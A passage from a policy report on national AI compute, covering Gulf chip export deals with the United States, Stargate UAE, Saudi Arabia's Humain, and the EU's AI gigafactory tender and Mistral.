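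Sahdev is right about data for language services, but compute matters more for a frontier model, and the Mission spreads its chips too thinly. At 40 percent of their peak speed, the 12,896 H100s from the first round could in theory complete 10²⁶ operations in about seven and a half months, which is as much training as most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. But ten companies supply these chips from different data centres, and the Mission divides the chips' time among hundreds of users. No Indian laboratory has yet shown that it could use so many chips well, and a single large run would leave few H100s for anyone else.

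If the 10,000 accelerators in the new bidding round were as fast as H100s and were all on one site, the government could let a single developer use them to complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in nine or ten months. The government instead plans to divide their time among start-ups, researchers and universities as they apply. That should produce more useful applications but makes an Indian frontier model less likely.

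## The UAE and Saudi Arabia: American chips on American terms

Unlike India, which divides a modest supply of chips among hundreds of users, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have planned a few sites as large as those of the leading American developers. Both have money, energy and land, but neither makes advanced chips, and in 2023 BIS began to require a licence to export them to either country. In return for access, they have invested in the United States, accepted limits on their dealings with China and given American companies a large role in their data centres.

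### G42 leaves its Chinese suppliers

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, the country's main AI company. G42 at first dealt with both the US and China. It used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. In January 2024 the chairman of a US congressional committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restrictions on G42.

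By then G42 had begun to change suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. The newspaper reported two months later that G42 had sold its Chinese shares. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, under a security agreement that the companies drew up in consultation with the US and UAE governments.

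The break with China was not complete. Bloomberg reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company overseen by Sheikh Tahnoun, had taken over the fund that made the Chinese investments. Joshi finds that the UAE kept several partnerships with China, and that switching suppliers made it more reliant on Washington without making it independent.

### The 2025 agreement

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership and a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The White House said the American centres would be at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. In March 2025, the UAE had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United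 States over ten years.

Reuters reported that under the preliminary terms the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies with data centres in the country would get the rest. Over three years, G42's share would come to 300,000 chips. The standard national cap in the AI Diffusion Rule was about 50,000 H100s over a similar period.

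Suppose the UAE builds all five gigawatts and matches them with five in the United States. If G42 gets a fifth of the campus, it will run one gigawatt out of ten. The UAE may earn a return on the American sites, but it will not decide what runs on them.

The first licences were much smaller than the reported terms. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE and had new licences for another 60,400. Together these have the computing power of about 26,000 H100s. Later that month, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s each if they met security and reporting conditions. G42's allowance was about a third of its reported annual share.

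### Who can now buy chips without a licence

BIS widened access on 10 July 2026 with a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), that moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. The UAE is the only member outside the multilateral export control regimes, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). BIS cited the country's help in the war with Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States.

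The new status does not free AI chips from licensing. The law firm alert *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) explains that a shipment still needs a licence unless the recipient and all end users are on a list of approved organisations:

| Buyer in the UAE | Licence for advanced American chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not needed |
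| G42 and its cloud business, Core42 | Not needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company | Needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Needed, unless BIS adds them to the list |

Companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide.

G42's approval lasts nine months, so G42 must become a US company or obtain a new approval by April 2027. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that G42 has held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake, and cites experts who link the talks to its need for chips after that date. G42, the UAE's national AI champion, may therefore have to give up Emirati control to keep its supply of chips.

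Government agencies are in a much better position because their approval has no expiry date or quantity limit. But the approval does not cover their contractors or organisations that depend on their grants, which could exclude some of the laboratories that train Emirati models.

### Stargate UAE

The campus begins with Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion. G42 is building it through its subsidiary Khazna, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners.

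Khazna has finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December. They are now entering commissioning, the testing stage before normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nineteen months after the announcement, 4 percent of the planned campus is standing and none of it is in regular service. That is still fast, given that the Carnegie estimate for a major project in the UAE was 22 months from approval to running chips, and that work on this one continued through a war.

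Even the first 200 megawatts could train a frontier model. OpenAI ran about 100,000 GB200s on a little more power than that in Texas. If the Abu Dhabi buildings hold the same number, and each chip is as fast as a B200 and reaches 40 percent of its peak, the cluster will perform:

100,000 × 2,250 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 13 days. G42 could do it in a little over five weeks with its own allowance of 35,000 chips.

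The partners talk more about inference. OpenAI has promoted the site as a way to serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population. The site would run American models, and Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said it would be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

### Falcon and K2

The UAE also trains its own open-weight models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded research centre in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon series. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence makes K2. The rule of thumb for pretraining gives these estimates for three of their largest models:

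| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B, September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon-H1, May 2025 | 34 billion | 18 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-V2, December 2025 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |

Falcon 180B was one of the largest open-weight models of its day, and its developers placed it between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They trained it on 4,096 A100 chips rented from Amazon. Over the next two years, frontier models advanced quickly, but the size of these Emirati training runs barely changed. Training K2-V2, a later Emirati model, took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

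The gap in test scores is also wide. Nvidia had the best open-weight model from outside China in July 2026, so any Falcon or K2 model on the Artificial Analysis index scored at least 21 points below Claude Fable 5.

K2 Think, a reasoning model from September 2025, had looked more impressive because the university reported that, with 32 billion parameters, it matched far larger models in mathematics. Researchers at ETH Zurich then found that its training data overlapped with the test questions and that the comparison with other models was unfair. In their own tests, it did no better than other open models of about its size. The university had also built K2 Think by further training Alibaba's Qwen, and released it four months after the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China. The UAE can remove Huawei equipment more easily than it can avoid Chinese software that anyone can download. The university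 based the next version, K2 Think V2, on its own K2-V2 model.

A shortage of chips no longer explains the whole gap, since G42's 35,000 GB300s could repeat the pretraining of K2-V2 in about two days. The UAE has so far put far more money into data centres than into the researchers and experiments that a frontier laboratory needs. Smaller models also suit some of its aims, such as better AI in Arabic, the speciality of G42 and the university's Jais model.

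### Humain's plans and what it has built

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which manages about $900 billion for the state, set up Humain in May 2025. The company rents out computing power, develops an Arabic model called ALLaM and invests in foreign AI companies. Hancock reports that Humain plans 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034.

Saudi Arabia's data centres, including those for ordinary cloud services, had a total capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, up from 68 in 2021. Humain has only part of this capacity.

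| Project | Announced | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with AMD chips | Part of a plan for up to 500 megawatts | First systems serving customers since August |
| Expansion with Nvidia | Up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 GPUs | First deliveries due in the fourth quarter |
| New site in Riyadh | 100 megawatts, with an option for 200 | Out to tender in October |
| Data centre for xAI | 500 megawatts | Agreement announced in November 2025 |

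TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) describes the AMD systems, and EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives the number of Nvidia GPUs. The Riyadh contract is worth about $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). That would cover engineering and construction. At Colossus's prices, the chips for such a site would cost more than twice as much.

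American customers will use much of this capacity. *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) reports that an unnamed American customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts in the Nvidia expansion. Amazon is also building a cloud region in the kingdom. In *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, Combs (2026) expected it to open before the end of the year.

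Humain has fewer chips approved than it wants. In November 2025 it announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States over three years, but the licence it received that month covered 35,000. Saudi Arabia did not get the upgrade the UAE received in July 2026, so Humain still needs a licence for chips it brings into the kingdom. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's.

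Money is the other constraint. At Colossus's prices, the hardware for 1.9 gigawatts would cost about $44 billion. The Public Investment Fund wants its companies to rely less on state money, so Humain plans to list its shares by 2029 and raise a $2.5 billion fund for data centres. That $2.5 billion would buy hardware for about 110 megawatts. Humain also signed $667 million of financing deals with Infra, a state infrastructure fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

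Humain is using its investments to find customers. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, says its planned venture capital fund of at least $10 billion will back only companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom. This can increase use of the data centres, but it makes it harder to tell how many customers would have come without the money.

### A draft law for foreign data

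In April 2025 the Saudi telecoms regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which applies the idea of a data embassy to AI. It would create three kinds of site:

| Type | Who runs it | Whose law governs the data |
|---|---|---|
| Private hub | A foreign government, for its own use | The foreign state's, with protections like those of an embassy |
| Extended hub | A company, under an agreement between the two governments | The foreign state's |
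| Virtual hub | A provider in Saudi Arabia, for its customers | That of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia has approved |

An Asian government short of electricity could, for example, run a health model in Riyadh under its own privacy law. But the draft can change only Saudi law. A country that bans the export of health records would have to amend that ban before its hospitals could use the site, and any American claims over the operator and the chips would remain.

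The law would give Saudi courts less power over the data of American companies' customers. This would remove one of the main risks those companies face when building in the kingdom and make a Saudi data centre legally more like one in Texas.

### Whose compute is it?

Most of the evidence suggests that these clusters extend American capacity abroad. Eight American companies can bring chips into the UAE indefinitely, while G42 can do so for nine months. American companies would get about 80 percent of the chips under the reported Emirati terms, and one American customer takes 60 percent of Humain's latest expansion with Nvidia. OpenAI and Oracle will operate Stargate UAE, so the US government can demand data from them or order them to stop serving a customer. Since the order of June 2026, Gulf governments have had reason to take that possibility seriously.

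The UAE does gain some computing capacity of its own. G42's chips will keep working if its approval expires, and Emirati agencies can buy more. Abu Dhabi also controls the land, the electricity supply and the guards. In a serious dispute it could take over tens of thousands of American-owned chips, but it would get no spare parts or new models and would probably lose its investments in the United States. Those losses make a seizure unlikely, but the possibility gives the UAE some bargaining power that a country renting chips in the United States lacks.

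Both states have also bought stakes in frontier AI companies. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Humain put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026. Shareholders of this size may get early access or a better price, but they do not get the model weights or methods.

Saudi Arabia has less independence than the UAE because even Humain needs a licence for its chips. The UAE has enough computing power within reach to train a frontier model, so it could still become an exception. A training run of 10²⁶ operations by an Emirati laboratory on Emirati-owned chips would be good evidence of dispersal. The runs in the table above are at most a twentieth of that size.

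### The Iran war

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times.

Iran threatened Stargate UAE too. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. No damage to the site has been reported. Builders took steps to protect their staff and kept working, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. The first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026, so any delay so far is short.

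The war may change the rest of the campus much more. Six people told Reuters the UAE was revising the plan, and four said the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, sites inside mountains for military data, and defences against drones and missiles. G42 said work was progressing as planned and the company continuously reviewed the details.

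Several smaller sites are harder to destroy in one attack, but they need more guards, backup power and cooling. They could still support large training runs, because the first phase alone would be a gigawatt and a signal crosses the UAE by optical fibre in about two milliseconds, fast enough to link sites for some kinds of training.

The damage to Amazon's sites shows a risk of data localisation. A bank that must keep its records inside a small country cannot simply switch to servers in Frankfurt when missiles hit the local ones. The war gives Gulf governments a reason to keep backups abroad, as Estonia does, and makes it harder for them to promote their own territory as a safe place for other countries' data.

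### The dispute of November 2026

American developers have been looking abroad partly because building at home has become harder. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. In the November elections, voters backed limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots, according to Yicai's *白宫欲推“本土化”，地方选举却亮红灯* (2026), a Chinese business news report.

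On 20 November, President Trump said that American companies must not build data centres abroad and would face huge taxes or penalties if they did. *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* (Hale, 2026) describes this as a move towards a ban. Yicai reports that Trump admitted he had not fully discussed the idea with his team, and that there was no formal order or tax rate. The threat came a day after BIS's remote access rule took effect, and it conflicted with his agreement with the UAE.

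The threat has changed nothing legally, but it has made long-term contracts riskier. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) puts the region's planned projects at $153 billion. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) offers the more hopeful view that uncertainty in the United States could give Gulf technology companies an edge.

A tax would affect some arrangements more than others. Microsoft would be an obvious target because it builds its own capacity abroad. OpenAI might avoid the tax because G42 is building Stargate UAE. But G42 has to become American to be sure of getting its chips, and it could then owe the tax itself for building in Abu Dhabi.

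The remote access rule has a more definite effect because it also applies to Gulf data centres with large Chinese customers. However, BIS left the UAE and Saudi Arabia off its list of places with a high risk of diversion.

### Security objections

The oldest worry is that chips sent to the Gulf will end up in China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that inspectors can simply count the servers, because they come in racks eight feet tall that weigh two tons. Counting is a good way to guard against smuggling from a few huge sites, and better than any method available for hundreds of small buyers in South-East Asia. But inspectors cannot tell from a count who is using the chips remotely. For that, the United States depends on operators' records and, at G42's own sites, on G42 itself, which worked closely with Huawei until a few years ago.

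Theft of model weights is harder to guard against. To run its models in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to put their weights on servers there, within reach of local staff and foreign spies. It can encrypt the weights, employ its own guards and keep its strongest models in the United States. Each precaution reduces the risk, but withholding the strongest models also gives the UAE less for its money.

Supporters of the sales also argue that if America refuses, the Gulf will buy from Huawei. But Huawei has shortages at home, so it could hardly equip a five-gigawatt campus as well. It might be able to over a decade, and customers who had built everything around American chips would then be less likely to switch.

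The shortage of sites in the United States is a better reason to build in the Gulf. If local opposition and slow grid connections delay American projects for years, capacity in Abu Dhabi could help American companies stay ahead of China, despite the extra risk. But the agreement with the UAE also calls for an equal amount of new capacity in the United States, where projects would face the same opposition and delays.

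Another objection is that a conflict of interest may have influenced the US decisions. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoun had agreed to buy 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company for $500 million, four days before Trump took office. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and the report does not show that the investment affected chip policy. But the sheikh controls G42, which gained access to chips that the previous administration had restricted. Published licence conditions and independent inspections would let outsiders judge the sales on their security merits.

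## The European Union: gigafactories and sovereign cloud

The European Union has about 450 million people and some of the world's strictest privacy laws, but it had under 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. Its only notable developer of general-purpose models is the French company Mistral. Unlike the Gulf states, which accepted American conditions to get their compute, EU governments want compute that American law cannot reach, although they too need American chips.

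### What the GDPR allows

The GDPR lets companies send personal data outside Europe if they meet certain conditions. The easiest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country, such as Japan, protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Companies can then send data there without further permission. For other countries, they usually sign standard contract clauses that bind the recipient to European rules, and they must check that local law lets the recipient comply.

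Court rulings have made transfers of personal data to the United States unreliable. In 2015 and again in 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down adequacy decisions for the United States, in cases that began with complaints from the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The court found that American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data and that Europeans had no proper way to challenge it. The EU's General Court upheld a third arrangement, dating from 2023, in September 2025, and the French politician who had brought the case appealed.

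In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending data to the United States under standard contractual clauses. Two years later it fined TikTok €530 million, largely because staff in China could open European users' data remotely. Storing data in Europe therefore does not satisfy the GDPR if people elsewhere can read it.

The CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad, which gives buyers a reason to consider who owns a server as well as where it is. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent, though he said this had never happened. A month earlier, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned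 him. Microsoft denied cutting off its services to the court. The order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models then showed that buyers could lose access to whole products.

### What a sovereign cloud has to offer

Sellers use "sovereign cloud" for anything from an American service with a data centre in Frankfurt to one with European owners, staff and software. In October 2025 the Commission published a scoring system for its own cloud purchases. The system rates a service on eight objectives, each from level 0 (full foreign control) to level 4 (full EU control). The Commission rejects any bidder that misses the minimum level on any objective. It then ranks the rest by a weighted score, in which the supply chain counts for 20 percent and exposure to foreign law for 10 percent.

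The weighting lets a company under American law make up for a poor legal score with better scores on other objectives, unless the buyer sets a high minimum for the legal objective. No AI service that depends on Nvidia chips could truthfully claim level 4 for its supply chain.

France's SecNumCloud certificate limits shareholders from outside the EU to 24 percent of a cloud provider individually and 39 percent combined. Yet S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, received the certificate in December 2025 for a service built on Google's software. Governments have failed to agree on a similar rule for the whole EU. Drafts of an EU cloud security certificate contained ownership conditions until negotiators removed them in 2024.

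The Commission wants the Cloud and AI Development Act to speed up permits for data centres, set common rules for public cloud purchases and triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The Act is still a proposal, part of the technological sovereignty package that the Commission presented before the June order. It binds nobody until the European Parliament and national governments agree on a text, which often takes more than a year. *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), a page on the EU's official Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, wrongly describes the Act as already "at work".

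### From AI factories to gigafactories

The EU's compute programme began with public supercomputers. EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy these machines, now oversees 19 "AI factories", which give start-ups and small companies free support and access to computers (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, EuroHPC JU, 2026). The most powerful machine, JUPITER in western Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s. Scientists share it, so no AI developer can use the whole machine for months at a time.

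Gigafactories are meant to be several times larger, and private companies will build and run them. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced four, and the plan soon grew to as many as five. In November 2026 she spoke of seven for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide them into two sizes:

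| | Medium (up to four) | Large (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at opening, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum final size, in H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the opening phase | €100 million each | €200 million each |
| Possible EU money for expansion | Up to €400 million each | Up to €800 million each |
| Countries offering to host | Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
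| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists the countries, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives the deadlines.

The plan is smaller than it sounds because of the unit used in the first two rows. Slides from EuroHPC JU in 2025 described sites with more than 100,000 advanced processors. The tender uses equivalents of the H100, a chip from 2022, although bidders are expected to install the newest chips. About 44,000 of Nvidia's B200s would match the combined 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s.

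Most of the €30 billion is also not yet committed. The Commission expects to attract about €20 billion of it from private investors. The other €10 billion is public money, half from the EU and half from national governments. Only €1 billion of the EU's half comes from the current budget (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The remaining €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments are still negotiating. With matching national contributions, the firm public commitment is about €2 billion.

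The full €10 billion may never be spent, because the EU pays at most 17 percent of the cost of computing equipment. At Colossus's price of $35,000 a chip and $1.14 to the euro, equipment for the smallest gigafactory that qualifies as large would cost about €3.1 billion. The EU's share would then be just over €500 million, about half the advertised maximum.

### No site chosen yet

No gigafactory exists, and EuroHPC JU has not chosen any sites. By June 2025, companies and public bodies had submitted 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations*. The proposals were not binding. The formal call was planned for early 2026 but did not open until 30 July.

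Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that EuroHPC JU moved the deadline in October from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders for large contracts usually file in the last days. The later extension for medium-sized sites reflects government budgeting more than bidders' interest, as some governments needed extra time to get the money into their national budgets.

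Several bidders have named locations. In Spain, the Catalan government has approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land at Móra la Nova for a gigafactory, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026). Portugal is backing a site at Sines, a port with submarine cables, and The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) puts the national contribution at up to €200 million. France has promised to buy €100 million of computing time from a gigafactory on its territory. Nokia, the Swedish telecoms company Telia and three partners plan to spread a gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, as Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026) reports.

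The gigafactories will almost certainly use American chips. To follow up on the EU's trade deal with the United States, the Commission signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The letters do not bind the US government, which could change its export rules. The tender only encourages bidders to add European chips during the expansion. Its terms are firmer on software, with European-controlled cloud and AI software expected to be running within four years of opening.

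### One gigafactory and the largest American cluster

EuroHPC JU expects to choose the winning gigafactory bids in early 2027. Each winner has up to 18 months after signing its contract to open its gigafactory. If they sign that spring, the first phase should be running by late 2028. The expansion has to wait for the next EU budget and may take another year after that.

The table shows how long each site would need for 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, if a single developer had the whole site and reached 40 percent of peak speed:

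| Site | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, running now | 24,000 | 4 months |
| Large gigafactory at opening, about late 2028 | 40,000 | 10 weeks |
| Large gigafactory at its minimum final size | 100,000 | 4 weeks |
| Colossus 2, its owner's target in November 2026 | 1.4 million | 2 days |

A finished large gigafactory would have about 7 percent of the power planned for Colossus 2. It would have half as many H100-equivalents as the first Colossus had chips in March 2025. All seven gigafactories, at their minimum size, would together have 600,000 H100-equivalents, about 43 percent of Colossus 2's target.

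The gap will probably be wider by the time the gigafactories open. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading clusters grew about 2.5-fold a year. If growth continued at that rate from Colossus 2's planned capacity, the leading site in late 2028 would have nearly 9 million H100-equivalents, more than 200 times as many as a large gigafactory at opening. Power shortages could slow the leaders, but even without further growth, a large gigafactory would open with 3 percent of Colossus 2's planned capacity.

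A European laboratory could still train a serious model on such a machine if it got enough time. The tender requires operators to give exceptionally heavy public jobs, such as training a large model, a single undivided block of chips, but only on a "best-efforts basis" and around the work of their commercial customers.

### Electricity, permits and customers

Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China, according to a Commission report cited in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). A large gigafactory needs at least 150 megawatts, or about 1.3 terawatt-hours a year. If it paid €100 per megawatt-hour and an American rival paid €50, it would spend €66 million more a year on electricity. Over five years that is about €330 million, which is a real handicap but probably not a decisive one, given that EuroHPC JU expects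 each site to cost €4 billion to €5 billion.

Permitting delays could do more damage. The Carnegie model allows 42 months for a major project in Germany, more than twice the 18 months in the tender, so the winners will need sites where much of the preparation is already done. Castaño (2026) reports in *Llum verda urbanística a la polèmica gigafactoria d'intel·ligència artificial* that the Catalan government has given final planning approval for Móra la Nova despite local opposition over the environmental impact. In Portugal, the head of the German chamber of commerce named bureaucracy as German investors' main worry.

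The hardest problem may be finding customers. EuroHPC JU's earlier *FAQs AI Gigafactories* let companies choose between an upfront public contribution to their equipment and a guaranteed purchase of computing time. The final tender offers only the purchase, with payments over five years once the site is running, so a company must borrow billions before it receives any public money.

Tim Höttges, chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, said in November 2026 that his investors could not finance a gigafactory on these terms. He had expected public buyers to use 30 to 35 percent of the capacity but now thinks 10 to 15 percent is the most he could get, Bernhard, in *Ausverkauft*, reports. A rough calculation supports him. In the opening phase of a large gigafactory, the EU and the host country would together spend €400 million over five years. At an assumed price of €2 per H100-hour, that buys 200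 million hours, and 40,000 chips provide about 1.75 billion hours in five years:

200 million ÷ 1.75 billion ≈ 11 percent

Höttges also complained that operators must reserve 60 percent of their capacity for the public sector, which is hard to reconcile with such a small purchase. He may have been referring to the 60 percent of publicly bought time at a large site that the tender assigns to development platforms.

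European companies want AI computing. Deutsche Telekom's AI data centre in Munich sold out within months of opening in February 2026. Siemens and Daimler Truck use it, and developers are training a German language model there. Deutsche Telekom is doubling the number of chips and raising the site's power to 20 megawatts. A large gigafactory needs more than seven times as much power, so selling out the Munich site does not prove that there is enough demand to fill one. Ferri Abolhassan, who runs the company's IT services business, said that money, land and even electricity were available, but that everyone who offers them asks whether the operator can find customers.

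### Mistral

Mistral is the best test of whether Europe can produce frontier models, because it has political support, owns Nvidia chips and employs engineers who have built competitive models. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, most of it from the Dutch equipment maker ASML, at a valuation of €11.7 billion. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million from banks for a data centre with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. It aims to have 200 megawatts of data-centre capacity across Europe by the end of 2027.

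If a GB300 is at least as fast as a B200, the Paris site would match about 31,000 H100s. Mistral, a private company, would then have more AI computing power at one site than JUPITER has, and more than a medium gigafactory must have when it opens. It could complete 10²⁶ operations there in about three months, or in about three weeks with 200 megawatts of similar equipment. It would reach 200 megawatts before the first gigafactory opens.

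Yet Mistral's models are well behind. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, is a mixture-of-experts model with 41 billion active parameters, trained on 3,000 H200s. Three months on those chips at 40 percent of peak speed would provide about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of 10²⁶. Mistral says the model ranked sixth among open-weight models on the voting site Arena at its release. In July 2026 Mistral's open-weight models, like the Emirati ones, scored at least 21 points below Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. McNeil writes that Mistral has not kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek.

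The new site eases Mistral's chip shortage, so its next large models will show how much of the gap was due to a lack of chips. But money will remain a problem. The share sale and the loan together come to about $2.8 billion, an amount that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in less than four weeks in the third quarter of 2026. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Mistral's annualised revenue had passed $400 million, and by May Anthropic's was about a hundred times that amount.

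Mistral may not need to reach the frontier to succeed as a business. Banks, armies and ministries that want a European supplier can run its open-weight models on their own servers, and for many office tasks a model a year behind the best is good enough. But the leading models are much better at cyber-defence and AI research, so Mistral offers European governments less protection against another cut-off in those fields.

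### A few large sites, many small ones, or American capacity

Supporters of pooling can point out that the seven minimum gigafactories, combined at one site, could complete 10²⁶ operations in about five days. Only this version of the programme might support a frontier developer, but it would need about 930 megawatts in one place and a laboratory able to use the computing power.

The funding rules discourage governments from pooling their money. According to the EuroHPC JU document, a government commits money to a site on its own territory, and the commitment lapses if EuroHPC JU selects no site there. A Polish minister would find it hard to defend sending hundreds of millions of euros to a data centre in Spain. EuroHPC JU expects the seven projects to reach at least seven countries, but it requires each project to have 75,000 H100-equivalents at a single site.

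Spreading compute across several sites also has practical advantages. A grid can supply 150 megawatts sooner than a gigawatt, an accident or attack at one site would do less damage, and inference and fine-tuning do not need one huge cluster. These are good reasons if the aim is to help European companies use AI, but they do not help a laboratory that wants to compete with OpenAI.

Buying American capacity under European law is the quickest option. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate European cloud in the German state of Brandenburg, run by local companies with staff in the EU. American providers have the newest chips and established software, and their customers avoid the risk of relying on an unfinished gigafactory. But Amazon still owns the service, so American authorities may be able to demand data from it. Arrangements like S3NS, where a European company operates American software,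 give better legal protection but still depend on American updates.

The gigafactories may end up with some capacity that meets the EU's sovereignty conditions and some that does not. The tender requires a lead company under EU control, and data on the site's operations must stay in the EU. But large "anchor customers", including American cloud companies, can run their part of the site on their own terms, without meeting the sovereignty conditions. Only the duty to screen users covers the whole site. In March 2026 KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, had asked EuroHPC JU to exclude any consortium dominated by non-European cloud companies. The tender prevents these companies from leading a consortium but lets them take much of the site's capacity.

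Public buyers would pay for perhaps a tenth of the computing time, and American cloud companies are the most obvious tenants for the rest. They would make the sites easier to finance, and the chips would be in Europe, but European developers would have fewer of them to use. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a commentary from the European think tank Open Future, expresses doubt that a programme that uses public money mainly to guarantee demand will deliver the independence the Commission promises.

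National governments disagree about how much independence they want. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026), at the end of November the EU's envoy for industrial AI presented a blueprint for catching up with the United States and China, while Ireland defended US technology. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Von der Leyen says technological sovereignty will require the €500 billion in the headline, but no budget includes that sum.

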